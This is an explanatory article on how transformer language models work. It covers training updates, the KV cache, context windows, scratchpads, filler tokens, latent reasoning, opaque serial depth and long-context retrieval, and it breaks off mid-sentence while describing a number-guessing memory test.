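# Weights, context and self-report: what transformer language models change in training and while running

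## What training changes and what a running model changes

A transformer language model is a program that takes in text and computes, for every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and most other chatbots run on models of this kind. The transformer design stacks near-identical layers of arithmetic, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. A developer sets the weights in training, and they normally stay the same after release, however many people use the model.

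Telling a model in a chat that it did well changes none of its weights, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the publication Transformer. Yet a chatbot can repeat in its tenth message a name that the user gave in the first, and some products bring up facts from conversations months old. According to the same article, what Claude seems to remember about a person is kept in a separate database, which it can consult much like an attached file. Anything a model takes from a conversation must therefore be held outside the weights, and where it is held determines how long it lasts and who else it reaches. This also affects what a model can truthfully say about itself, since a self-report counts as introspection only if it depends on the state it describes.

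### The gradient step

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in July 2024, is convenient for arithmetic because its dimensions are public. It has about eight billion weights, which start out random. During training, software runs the model on a passage of text and compares its predictions with the tokens that actually came next. The usual measure of error, the loss $L$, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.

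The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry states how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A gradient step moves every weight the other way:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\nabla_W L$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) gives a peak value of 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the 8B model, so a weight whose gradient is 0.5 would drop by 0.00015. Real optimisers also rescale each weight's step according to its recent gradients. A single step barely changes the model's output, but the largest Llama 3 model trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which at 16 million tokens per step is roughly a million steps.

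Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all change weights by steps of this form, but they use different losses. Pretraining uses the next-token loss on a very large, varied collection of text, and produces a model that contains a lot of knowledge but does not yet follow instructions. Fine-tuning continues training on a narrower set of data, which for a chatbot means example requests with good answers. Meta's team followed it with direct preference optimisation, which takes pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a procedure such as a maths checker or a second model trained on human judgements scores them, and the step makes high-scoring answers more probable. All training after pretraining is called post-training. Developers can also freeze the original weights and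 train a small added set, which is called low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

The length of text a model can handle depends partly on its training. Meta pretrained its largest Llama 3 model on stretches of 8,000 tokens, then needed a further stage of training to extend its context window (the text it can take into account at once) to 128,000 tokens.

### One token through the layers

A model in use performs only the first part of a training step, computing probabilities for the next token. Nobody supplies the true next token, so there is no loss to compute and no update to subtract from the weights.

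When a model processes the text "The capital of Australia is", software first splits the text into tokens and replaces each token with its embedding, a row from a table of weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, each embedding is a vector of 4,096 numbers. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token's position that every layer reads from and adds to. At the last token, "is", this vector at first holds nothing about Australia or capitals.

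Attention is the step that brings such information in. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, write out the equations for the family of designs to which Llama belongs. Each layer first rescales the residual vector to a standard size. It then multiplies the result by three matrices of weights to get three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value, and rotates the query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The query $q_t$ of the current token $t$ meets the key $k_j$ of every token $j$ up to and including itself, and the match determines how much of the value $v_j$ flows in:

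$$\alpha_{tj}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{128})}{\sum_{i\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{128})},\qquad \text{head}_t=\sum_{j\le t}\alpha_{tj}\,v_j$$

The fraction on the left is a softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to one. If three tokens scored 4, 2 and 0 after the division, their shares would be about 87, 12 and 2 per cent. So if the query at "is" fits the key at "Australia" well, most of what arrives at "is" comes from "Australia".

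Llama 3.1 8B runs 32 such heads in parallel in each layer, each working with vectors of 128 numbers. Another matrix converts their combined output to 4,096 numbers, which the layer adds to the residual stream. A small network called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately. It expands the vector to 14,336 numbers, transforms them, shrinks the result back to 4,096 and adds that to the stream. This sequence repeats through 32 layers, each with its own weights.

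After the last layer, a final matrix and another softmax turn the vector at "is" into 128,000 probabilities, one for each token in the vocabulary. Suppose "Canberra" gets 0.9. Under greedy decoding, the software always chooses the most probable token. More commonly, it draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it sometimes chooses "Sydney". The software appends the chosen token to the text, and the next forward pass starts from the longer text.

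The sampled token contains very little information about the forward pass that produced it. A choice among 128,000 tokens carries at most 17 bits, whereas the pass computes thousands of numbers per layer. For example, the text does not show whether "Canberra" was much more probable than the alternatives or only slightly more.

### The KV cache

Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so appending a token doesn't change the keys and values of the tokens before it. A program can therefore save those keys and values, in what is called the KV cache, and run only the new token through the layers at each step.

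Its size follows from the model's dimensions. Llama 3.1 8B economises by letting four query heads share one key head and one value head, so it has only 8 of each per layer. Meta's paper lists 32 layers, 32 attention heads and a model dimension of 4,096, which gives 128 numbers per head, and *AQUA* (2025), a paper on cheaper attention that uses the same model as its main test case, states the 128 outright. At two bytes per number, each token adds

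$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes}$$

where the first 2 counts keys and values and the last is the bytes. That is 128 KiB for a token which, in English text, averages about four characters. A full window of 131,072 tokens needs 16 GiB. The weights, eight billion numbers at two bytes each, take up about 15 GiB, so one long conversation can occupy as much memory as the model itself. Without the sharing of key and value heads the cache would come to 64 GiB.

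Newer designs need much less cache memory per token. Sebastian Raschka, who tabulates the cache sizes of open models, estimates 144 KiB per token for Qwen3 8B, 68.6 KiB for the far larger DeepSeek V3 and about 9.6 KiB for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which stores compressed entries for groups of tokens. The V4-Pro figure covers only the part of the cache that keeps growing with the text. Raschka warns that actual memory use is usually higher than such estimates because serving software adds padding and buffers.

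The cache is large, but the text and the weights determine everything in it. Each key and value is computed from frozen weights and a residual vector, which is itself computed from frozen weights and the tokens up to that point. If the cache is deleted, the model can rebuild it by processing the text again. Qasim and colleagues tested this on six models with 135 million to 4 billion weights. Under greedy decoding, each model's 30-token output was identical with and without a cache. Generation without a cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long, and the slowdown grows with the length of the text.

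In another test, they ran a small model, SmolLM2-135M, on the question "What language is spoken in France?" and overwrote its residual stream at one layer with the stream from a question about the capital of Australia. The output became "Canberra" whichever of the 30 layers they overwrote. Both results follow from the equations, as the paper acknowledges, so they are more a check on the software than a discovery. The proof also assumes that the computer performs its operations in the same order both times.

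In Gemma 3 4B, one of the six models, 29 of the 34 layers attend only to a limited stretch of recent tokens. When Qasim and colleagues rebuilt its keys with a simple routine that ignored this limit, accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark fell from 49.2 to 25.0 per cent, the level expected from guessing. They also suggest storing one residual vector per token in place of the whole cache, which in Gemma would take 5 KB per token instead of 136 KB. But each layer computes its keys from its own version of the residual stream, so by their own equations the model must rerun the layers in between to get the other layers' keys from a single stored vector. Their timings seem to leave that work out.

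### Four places where information can sit

A chat application normally sends the whole conversation to the model again with each new message. Without a cache, the service would have to process the full history on every turn, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*. Providers therefore keep the KV cache for a while and reuse it when a new request begins with exactly the same text. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a minimum lifetime of five minutes, or an hour at a higher price. OpenAI offers 30 minutes or 12 hours on its recent models, and its documentation says the cache holds the key and value numbers, not the tokens. Neither company shares caches between customer organisations, according to *Prompt caching* and OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 101*.

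Prices roughly show how much work the cache saves. Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and $0.20 per million for tokens read from the cache, so processing a conversation of 100,000 tokens again costs 40 cents without the cache and 2 cents with it. OpenAI calculates that when ten requests share an opening, processing it for all ten costs 2.15 times as much as processing it once. Without the cache, it would cost ten times as much.

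| Place | How long it lasts | Who shares it | Who can read it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | Every user of that model | Anyone with the file can read the numbers; working out what they stand for takes research | Gradient steps to change them; about 15 GiB to hold Llama 3.1 8B |
| Activations and KV cache | One forward pass for most activations; minutes to hours for a cache that a provider keeps | Requests from one organisation that open with identical text | Later tokens, through attention; engineers with access to the running model | 128 KiB of fast memory per token in Llama 3.1 8B |
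| Text in the context window | As long as the application keeps sending it | One conversation | The model, and people who see the transcript | Processing with every request, and room in a limited window |
| Outside files | Until someone deletes them | Whoever has access, from one user to a whole company | People directly; the model once software copies the contents into its window | Cheap storage, plus a search and the price of the text it brings in |

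Users do not always see all the text in the context window. For example, OpenAI puts its own hidden instructions at the start of the prompt.

*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison of three levels. In its account, weights take the most resources to change and give the most stable recall, external memory takes fewer resources and is easier for people to inspect, and the context window is the quickest to use and the most volatile. The paper classes key-value caches as external memory. The caches described above fit better with activations, because a provider can delete one and compute it again from the text, but cannot do the same with a database of notes.

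A running model works from the text in its context window, which can differ from the current contents of the files it was copied from. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, takes standing instructions for a project from a file named CLAUDE.md. If a programmer edits that file in the middle of a session, the edit has no effect on the session, because the model keeps working from the old copy in its context.

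### Two senses of learning

People who disagree about whether language models learn from conversation often mean different things by "learn". In one sense, a model has learned something if it does better with certain text in its context than without it. For example, a user explains the house style of a newsletter, and the model follows it in the next draft. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it does not change the model's weights. In the other sense, a model has learned something only if the improvement remains after the text is removed.

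*Teaching AI to learn* uses a strict version of the second sense, counting only updates to weights as learning. By that definition, a deployed chatbot does not learn. Hou and colleagues instead define inference-time learning as storing something that influences later behaviour, whether in the weights or in an outside file. Extra computation on a question, such as sampling many answers and taking a vote, can improve the reply but usually doesn't count, because it leaves the system unchanged. Their definition is more useful for describing products, provided one distinguishes what the whole system has learned from what the model has learned.

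Clearing the context and asking again distinguishes the two senses. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the request contains an opening message from a user named Alex, who works on machine learning, then the model's greeting, and finally the question "What did I say I work on?" The model can easily answer from the earlier messages. If a developer deletes them and sends only the question, the weights are unchanged, but nothing in the request mentions machine learning, so the model can only guess or reply that it has no record. The KV cache doesn't help, because a provider reuses a cache only for a request with the same opening text. If the developer had successfully fine-tuned the model on facts about Alex, it would answer correctly without the earlier messages. Such training can also damage what the model knew before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

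The experimenter should ask the question before the lesson as well as after it, since the model may have learned the fact in pretraining or may guess it. One answer is weak evidence when the software samples at random, so each condition needs repeated trials. Outside files are the most likely source of a false result. If a product saves a note about Alex and pastes it into each new conversation, the model can answer correctly in what looks to the user like a fresh chat, because the note is in its context. Switching off memory and search prevents this, and a correct answer after that is evidence that the weights changed. The change may still be temporary, because some experimental models have fast weights, which change as the model reads and keep their new values until the software resets them.

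## Working through a problem on a scratchpad

A model's own output also goes into its context window, so the model can write down an intermediate result and use it later, much as a person does sums on paper. Researchers call text written for this purpose a scratchpad or a chain of thought, and reasoning models produce long ones before they answer. Like other text in the window, it doesn't change the model's weights.

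### Following five cups

Five cups stand in a row, ABCDE. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then those in positions 2 and 3, then those in positions 3 and 5. Which cup is now in position 5?

| Swap | Row afterwards | If the model writes each row | If it answers at once, going swap by swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | CBADE | Reads ABCDE and this swap in the text | Must form CBADE in its activations |
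| 2 and 3 | CABDE | Reads CBADE and this swap | Must form CABDE in a higher layer |
| 3 and 5 | CAEDB | Reads CABDE and this swap | Must form CAEDB in a layer higher still, then output B |

The rows have to move upwards because of how attention works. Attention in layer 21 reads keys and values that the model computed from the output of layer 20, at the current token or earlier ones. If the model first computes CBADE in layer 20, only layers 21 and above can use it, even at later tokens. The KV cache doesn't change this, since each layer reads only its own cached keys and values.

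Once the model writes CBADE as text, the letters enter the next forward pass as embeddings, below layer 1, so the model can use all its layers again for the next swap. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes writing a token as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero.

Five cups have only 120 possible orders, so storing the current order takes less than 7 bits. Tracking it through a long list of swaps is hard for a model with a fixed number of layers, because each update needs the result of the one before. The model can shorten the process by combining the first swap with the second while it combines the third with the fourth, then merging the results in pairs. A thousand swaps then take ten rounds, but the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list.

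### Early tests of scratchpads

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained Google language models to write out the steps of a calculation on a scratchpad before giving the answer. For 29 + 57, the training text showed that 9 + 7 gives 6 and carries 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 86. The researchers fine-tuned models with 2 million to 1 billion weights on 100,000 sums of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad could do such sums, but models trained only on the answers failed at every size. On sums of nine or ten digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely, while larger models with one did better than smaller ones.

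Scratchpads also helped on two other tasks, including when the model only saw a few examples in its prompt and its weights stayed the same:

| Task | Method | Direct answer | With scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating polynomials | Examples in the prompt | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Evaluating polynomials | Fine-tuning | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Predicting the output of simple Python programs | Examples in the prompt | 11% | 26.5% |
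| Predicting the output of simple Python programs | Fine-tuning | 20% | 41.5% |

The 26.5 per cent score depends on a change to the scoring rule. The model kept writing its final value under the wrong variable name, so it scored close to zero under the original rule. On programs written by people, with only 374 tasks to train on, the model scored 5 per cent with the scratchpad and 10 per cent with direct answers. Nye and colleagues improved the scratchpad results by adding more worked traces, including traces of programs the model had generated.

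The fine-tuning tests do not show why scratchpads help. A model trained on worked steps can write them later, but it also gets far more information in training than a model that sees only answers. Li and colleagues separated the two effects by training small transformers on the five-cup problem in three ways. One group learned from final answers only. Another learned to write the row after each step. A third had to predict the same rows during training but could not read them back as text. Only the models that wrote the rows did well. The others mostly scored about 20 per cent, the rate for guessing one of five items.

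When the task was instead to add up numbers and keep only the remainder after division by 7, shallow models could learn it at moderate lengths without writing if they had the intermediate results as training targets, though writing still worked better. Addition is easier to do in parallel because numbers, unlike swaps, can be combined in any order.

### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, makes the limit precise. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. Each gate can take any number of inputs and computes AND, OR, NOT or majority (whether more than half of its inputs are 1). According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially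 all known results place transformers that write no intermediate tokens in TC⁰.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how this changes with the number of tokens written. If $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ is the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing $t(n)$ tokens, then

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n)+\log n)$$

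The left side is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about $t(n)$ steps. The right side is the set it can solve with about $t(n)+\log n$ cells of memory. Li and colleagues proved related results for transformers that use a fixed number of bits for each number, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the text's length.

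| Tokens written for input of length $n$ | Merrill and Sabharwal | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | Within TC⁰ | Within AC⁰, a smaller class without majority gates |
| About $\log n$ | Within L, the problems solvable with memory that grows as $\log n$ | Still within AC⁰ |
| About $n$ | At least everything a machine with a fixed number of states can do | The same |
| A power of $n$ | Exactly P, the problems an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time | P/poly, which allows a different program for each input length |

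A cup tracker has a fixed number of states (120), so about one written token per swap is enough. Li and colleagues' proof turns any computation into a circuit and uses one token for each gate's output. Attention fetches each gate's two inputs from the text, and the MLP computes the result.

Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions rely on attention that divides its weight evenly among the best-matching tokens and gives none to the others, whereas a real softmax gives every token some weight. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume that a token cannot attend to itself and that each layer can normalise a chosen part of the residual vector (projected pre-norm). Their upper limits hold without these assumptions.

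Li and colleagues' theorem on five cups is about deciding whether a list of $n$ rearrangements returns the row to its original order. A transformer of fixed depth can always decide this with $n$ written tokens, but without them no such transformer can do so for lists of every length, provided that TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. The proof uses David Barrington's 1986 result that any problem in NC¹ can be translated into a list of rearrangements of five items. A shallow circuit that tracked five cups could therefore be used to solve every problem in NC¹. The translation does not work with four cups, which circuits in TC⁰ can track.

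### Trained models against the theorems

A theorem of this kind rules out solving every input at every length, but a particular model might still fail only rarely, or only on inputs too long for any context window. The positive results show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training will find them.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) considers average accuracy instead of the worst case. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach on random inputs. Its test case uses the 60 of the 120 orders of five items that can be reached by an even number of swaps. On long random lists of these orders, the ceiling is 1 in 60, the same as guessing. That figure must also depend on the conjecture about TC⁰, because the task is as hard as anything in NC¹.

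He and colleagues trained small transformers to write each intermediate order, and these models got every list right, up to 128 items. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, about the same as guessing (1.7 per cent). Models trained to answer without writing could follow about 8 rearrangements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. The number of rearrangements grows faster than the number of layers, as one would expect if the models merge rearrangements in parallel.

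Some of the failures in the paper come from training rather than depth. Models that wrote down only every second order, or fewer, never did better than guessing, although combining two rearrangements should be easy for a four-layer model. On a task built partly from rearrangements of four items, models that wrote nothing down reached 25 per cent, although a shallow circuit could in theory reach 100.

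The same doubt applies to He and colleagues' tests of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. They described the task in words, as a series of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations. Qwen3-32B got 62 per cent right after four rotations when it could reason in writing. Without writing, no Qwen3 model got more than 3 per cent right. But a model with dozens of layers has more than enough depth for four rotations, and the models failed just as badly on versions that a shallow circuit can solve. He and colleagues count these failures as confirming their theory. It seems more likely that the models never learned to do unfamiliar table lookups without writing out the steps.

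On MATH-500, a set of competition-style maths problems, replacing the reasoning with filler lowered the accuracy of four open models by 52 to 60 percentage points, though they still solved 13 to 33 per cent of the problems. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Once a model has finished reasoning, the answer usually appears in one of the sentences, and a single forward pass can pick it out. After reading the first half of its own reasoning, Qwen3-32B solved 33 per cent of problems from the AIME 2024 competition, and that half already contained the answer to 38 per cent of the problems.

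### How much models do without writing

Experimenters can also measure computation that a model doesn't write out by adding filler tokens before the answer, such as a row of dots, that contain nothing about the problem. These tokens give the layers extra positions to compute at. The filler text is the same whatever the model computes there, so it carries no intermediate result back to layer 1. Viewed as a circuit, the computation therefore becomes wider but not deeper.

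An early study, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024), found that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common benchmarks with filler tokens than when they answered directly. Small transformers could learn to use filler, but only when trained on solutions that split into parallel parts. Pfau and colleagues warned against assuming that larger models would fail too.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that recent models benefit from filler without being trained to use it. He asked Gemini 3 Pro questions that require chaining three facts, and 300 tokens of counting raised its accuracy from 18 to 34 per cent, according to Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*. He also found that repeating the problem can help with maths. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports the same effect more widely, with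 better results in 47 of 70 tests and worse results in none. Tokens can attend only to earlier ones, so the model processes the start of a question without its end. When the question is repeated, every token in the second copy can draw on the whole question.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on two tasks, with reasoning switched off and ten solved examples in the prompt. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 100. Results for five of the models, in per cent correct, were:

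| Model | Five to seven nested operations: direct, then with filler | Four-digit multiplication: direct, then with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8, 57.0 | 71.8, 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0, 61.7 | 96.0, 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5, 32.7 | 70.6, 77.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0, 9.7 | 69.6, 69.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8, 99.9 | 98.5, 100.0 |

GPT-5.5 did almost all of this without any visible steps. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most from filler, rising from 61.7 to 91.7 per cent on nested operations. Neither model's provider lets outsiders insert text into a reply, and Baherwani and colleagues warn that this may have biased which answers they could count. Written reasoning still helps much more than filler on the same problems.

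Brauer and colleagues studied the filler positions in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task gives a short chain of equations, such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and asks for 3da − 79. The model has to compute 102, 81, 243 and 164 in turn. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these chains from 31 to 61 per cent. To see the intermediate values, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream in earlier layers and lists the tokens it would predict there. The values appeared across the filler dots, with later steps of the calculation in higher layers, much as they do in a single pass without filler. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the token for that value.

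They also copied the KV cache of the dots from one problem into another. In a task that adds a number to a recalled fact, such as Mozart's age at death, this moved the first problem's answer from about 96th to 11th place among the model's predictions for the second problem, and the model gave that answer 13 per cent of the time. The dots therefore held information that the answer depended on. Filler may not always help this way. In one multiplication test on Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler from attending to any earlier text, and the benefit remained. The filler had no access to the question, so it must have helped in some other way, perhaps by shifting attention.

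Filler can't raise the limit on depth, so if a model solves a chain of equations with filler, it already had enough layers to solve it. DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers, and the chain has only four steps. Its failures without filler are due more to poor use of those layers than to having too few.

### Feeding back vectors instead of words

In Llama 3.1 8B, a written token passes at most 17 bits to the next forward pass, whereas the final residual vector takes up 65,536 bits. In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues proposed using the final residual vector as the next input embedding, without choosing a token. Jonas Geiping and colleagues instead built a model that runs the same block of layers repeatedly before it outputs anything. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains the model to reason in new, abstract tokens that don't correspond to words.

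A vector fed back to layer 1 gives the model another pass through its layers, as a written token does, and it can carry much more detail. Theorems by He and colleagues also cover this latent reasoning. They show that a fixed number of extra passes leaves a model under the same limit as a single pass, so the number of vectors still has to grow with the problem. The limit also applies to models trained to stop writing their steps and answer at once. Yuntian Deng and colleagues trained a model this way that scored more than 50 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, without visible reasoning, but it has no more layers than before.

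Choosing a token has advantages over feeding back a vector. It rounds the model's state to one of a limited set of options, which Nye and colleagues expected would stop small errors from building up over many steps. It also makes training faster. When the worked steps are text, all the tokens are available in advance and the model can process every position at once, whereas each fed-back vector has to be computed in the previous pass.

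The main loss is that people can no longer read the intermediate steps. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) measures how much computation can go unread by the longest chain of dependent operations a model can perform between two readable points. It counts elementary operations such as additions, and puts the upper bound for Gemma 3 27B, an ordinary transformer, at 11,662 at its maximum text length. A single swap of cups would use many of these operations. If a model feeds back unreadable vectors, each one adds another full pass to the chain. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) finds that a related measure has grown slowly in open-weight models over recent years, mostly in line with the number of layers.

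A model's opaque depth depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma generates text by refining a draft over several passes instead of adding one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its opaque depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if nobody can interpret the information passed between refinements, and at 1.1 times if somebody can. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether an observer can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the intermediate state alone. Encouragingly, Brauer and colleagues, in their work on filler, recovered the intermediate values in 82 to 94 per cent of the problems that the model had solved. They used the residual stream at the filler positions, with another language model interpreting the logit lens output. However, they had chosen tasks whose intermediate values are single numbers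 or names, and a plan or an intention would be harder to find this way.

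## What a model keeps from a long conversation

Text in the context window, including a scratchpad, is useful only if the model can find the right part of it later. With short material, models do this much better than people. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) tested several models on ten classic tasks from memory research, including repeating lists of digits, and their recall was nearly perfect on all ten. Asking the models to imitate human forgetfulness generally made little difference, but their scores moved much closer to human ones when software forced them to work from a small, separate memory store.

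Long text is harder, and how much harder depends on whether the answer sits in one place or in many.

### Finding one passage

Attention is well suited to finding a single passage. If a query fits one key much better than the rest, most of the information comes from that token, wherever it is in the text. But the softmax divides attention among all the tokens, so a longer text requires a better match for the token to get the same share. Suppose the right token scores 10 higher than every other token. It gets 96 per cent of the attention among 1,000 others, but only 2 per cent among a million, where it would need a lead of about 14 to get half. Real models can use many heads and layers to narrow the search, so this calculation is only a reason to expect some difficulty.

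The best-known test, Needle in a Haystack, hides one sentence in a long unrelated text, and by 2025 leading models scored almost perfectly on it. Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models of that generation, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Chroma sells search software that lets developers send models less text, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

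A harder test, MRCR, adds near-copies of the target. According to LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*, the model receives a long artificial conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, and it must retrieve one particular instance. If the user has asked for eight poems about the sea and the question is about the third, the model has to work out the poems' order as well as find them. On an easier version with two matching requests in up to 128,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored 95 per cent in 2025, and nine models averaged 53 per cent.

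The version with eight matching requests, MRCR v2, is now the usual test for windows of a million tokens. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a post on a personal website, collected scores in March 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* added two newer models in September:

| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | Up to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 24.5% (at 1 million) |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 36.6% (512,000 to 1 million) |
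| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 76% (at 1 million) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% (512,000 to 1 million) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 96.3% (512,000 to 1 million) |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because some scores are for a single length and others for a range, and OpenAI reports the best score across levels of reasoning effort. Even so, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 37 to 96 per cent in about six months, so claims from early 2026 that models can't really use a million tokens are out of date for this kind of search.

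### Combining many passages

*Oolong* (2025) instead tests whether a model can classify many items in a long text and then aggregate the results. For example, the model might have to determine whether a thousand customer messages contain more complaints in March than in April. Questions that link two or three facts require information from far fewer places in the text.

To answer the complaints question, the model has to judge every message, which a single query can't do. If the question comes at the end of the text, the model processes all the messages before it reaches the word "complaint". A model looking for one sentence can misread hundreds of irrelevant messages and still find it, but when a model is counting, every misread message may change the total. A high MRCR score is therefore weak evidence that a model can count or compare across a long document.

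A model can fail to combine information even when the text is short. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) gave a model control of a small file system with three log files and a report. The first message lists which files are locked and which are unlocked. The model issues one command per turn. It must archive every unlocked log file, never touch a locked one, and leave the report locked at the end. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, it receives a message that a background job has toggled the lock on a named file, but the message doesn't include the new setting.

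To tell whether beta.log is locked, the model has to start from the file's initial setting and apply every later change, including any lock or unlock commands it issued itself. If the file started out locked and the job has toggled it twice, it is locked again. All of this information stays in the context window, and an episode lasts at most eight turns. Mouseli and Moayedi counted how many of the model's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. They ran the same weights with and without a scratchpad, and either kept the earlier scratchpads in the prompt or removed them.

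Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8 per cent of attempts without a scratchpad and in 1.4 to 2.3 per cent when it reasoned before each command. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 15.2 per cent without a scratchpad and 3.4 to 4.8 per cent with one. Filler dots of the same length as the reasoning did not give the same benefit. When the researchers inserted reasoning written for a history that differed in one lock, the models' commands followed that reasoning instead of the actual history.

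Keeping the old scratchpads in the prompt made little difference in these short episodes as long as the model reasoned afresh at each turn. It lowered Qwen3-8B's error rate by half a percentage point, which could be chance. In episodes of sixteen turns, it lowered the rate more, from 4.6 to 1.7 per cent. Both models are small, and larger ones may track locks well without writing anything.

### What happens to old scratchpads

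A chat template is the software that arranges a conversation into one text for the model. The templates for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 remove earlier reasoning by default, according to Mouseli and Moayedi, who cite the Qwen team's documentation. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) describes the same practice in standard chat interfaces, citing documentation from OpenAI and Hugging Face. In such products, the model can read its earlier answers but not the reasoning that led to them. Developers who run an open model can change the template.

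The main reason for the practice is that reasoning is long and takes up room in the window. Old conclusions can also mislead the model. Mouseli and Moayedi selected 75 points at which Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked. They then announced a toggle that locked it. When the model acted without fresh reasoning, it moved the newly locked file in 31 cases if its earlier replies were in the prompt, and in 10 if they were not. With both the replies and fresh reasoning, it still made the mistake 21 times. In all 21 cases the same file had been toggled before, and the model apparently confused the new announcement with an old one. In a repeat of the test, numbering the announcements reduced the errors from 26 to 13.

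### When the window fills up

A long programming session can fill even a context window of a million tokens. Many products then use compaction, in which the model writes a summary of the work so far and continues from that instead of the full text. The weights stay the same, but later tokens can no longer attend to anything the summary left out.

OpenAI writes that each compaction can lose details about why a fix failed or how a component behaves. Such losses are hard to avoid, because the model has to write the summary before it is clear which details will be needed. For example, a summary may record that a fix failed but omit the error message, so the model cannot recognise the message if it appears again ten hours later.

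Repeated compaction makes this worse, since each new summary is partly a summary of the last one. If a detail had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each round, its chance of surviving five rounds would be 59 per cent. A mistaken conclusion is also harder to correct. In the file-system test, the model could always check an old note against the full list of events, but after compaction it may have only the note.

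OpenAI has introduced a different method for GPT-6 Astra in Codex, its programming tool. The model can keep notes that carry over from one window to the next without being compressed each time, and it can search the earlier windows for a requirement or test result that the notes omit. It recovers the missing text only if it runs a search and uses the right search terms. OpenAI launched the method as an experimental option and said it would become the default for Astra within weeks.

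### Thinking of a number

All these tests concern things that somebody wrote down. People can also pick a number, keep it to themselves and answer questions about it. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can do the same.

In their game, the user asks the model to think of a whole number between 1 and 10 without saying it. A fixed reply follows, in which the model claims to have thought of one. The user then asks, for example, "Is the number you're thinking of 3?" Huang and colleagues asked about each of the ten numbers in 200 separate runs. If a player really has one number in mind and answers truthfully, the ten rates of "yes" must add up to 1:

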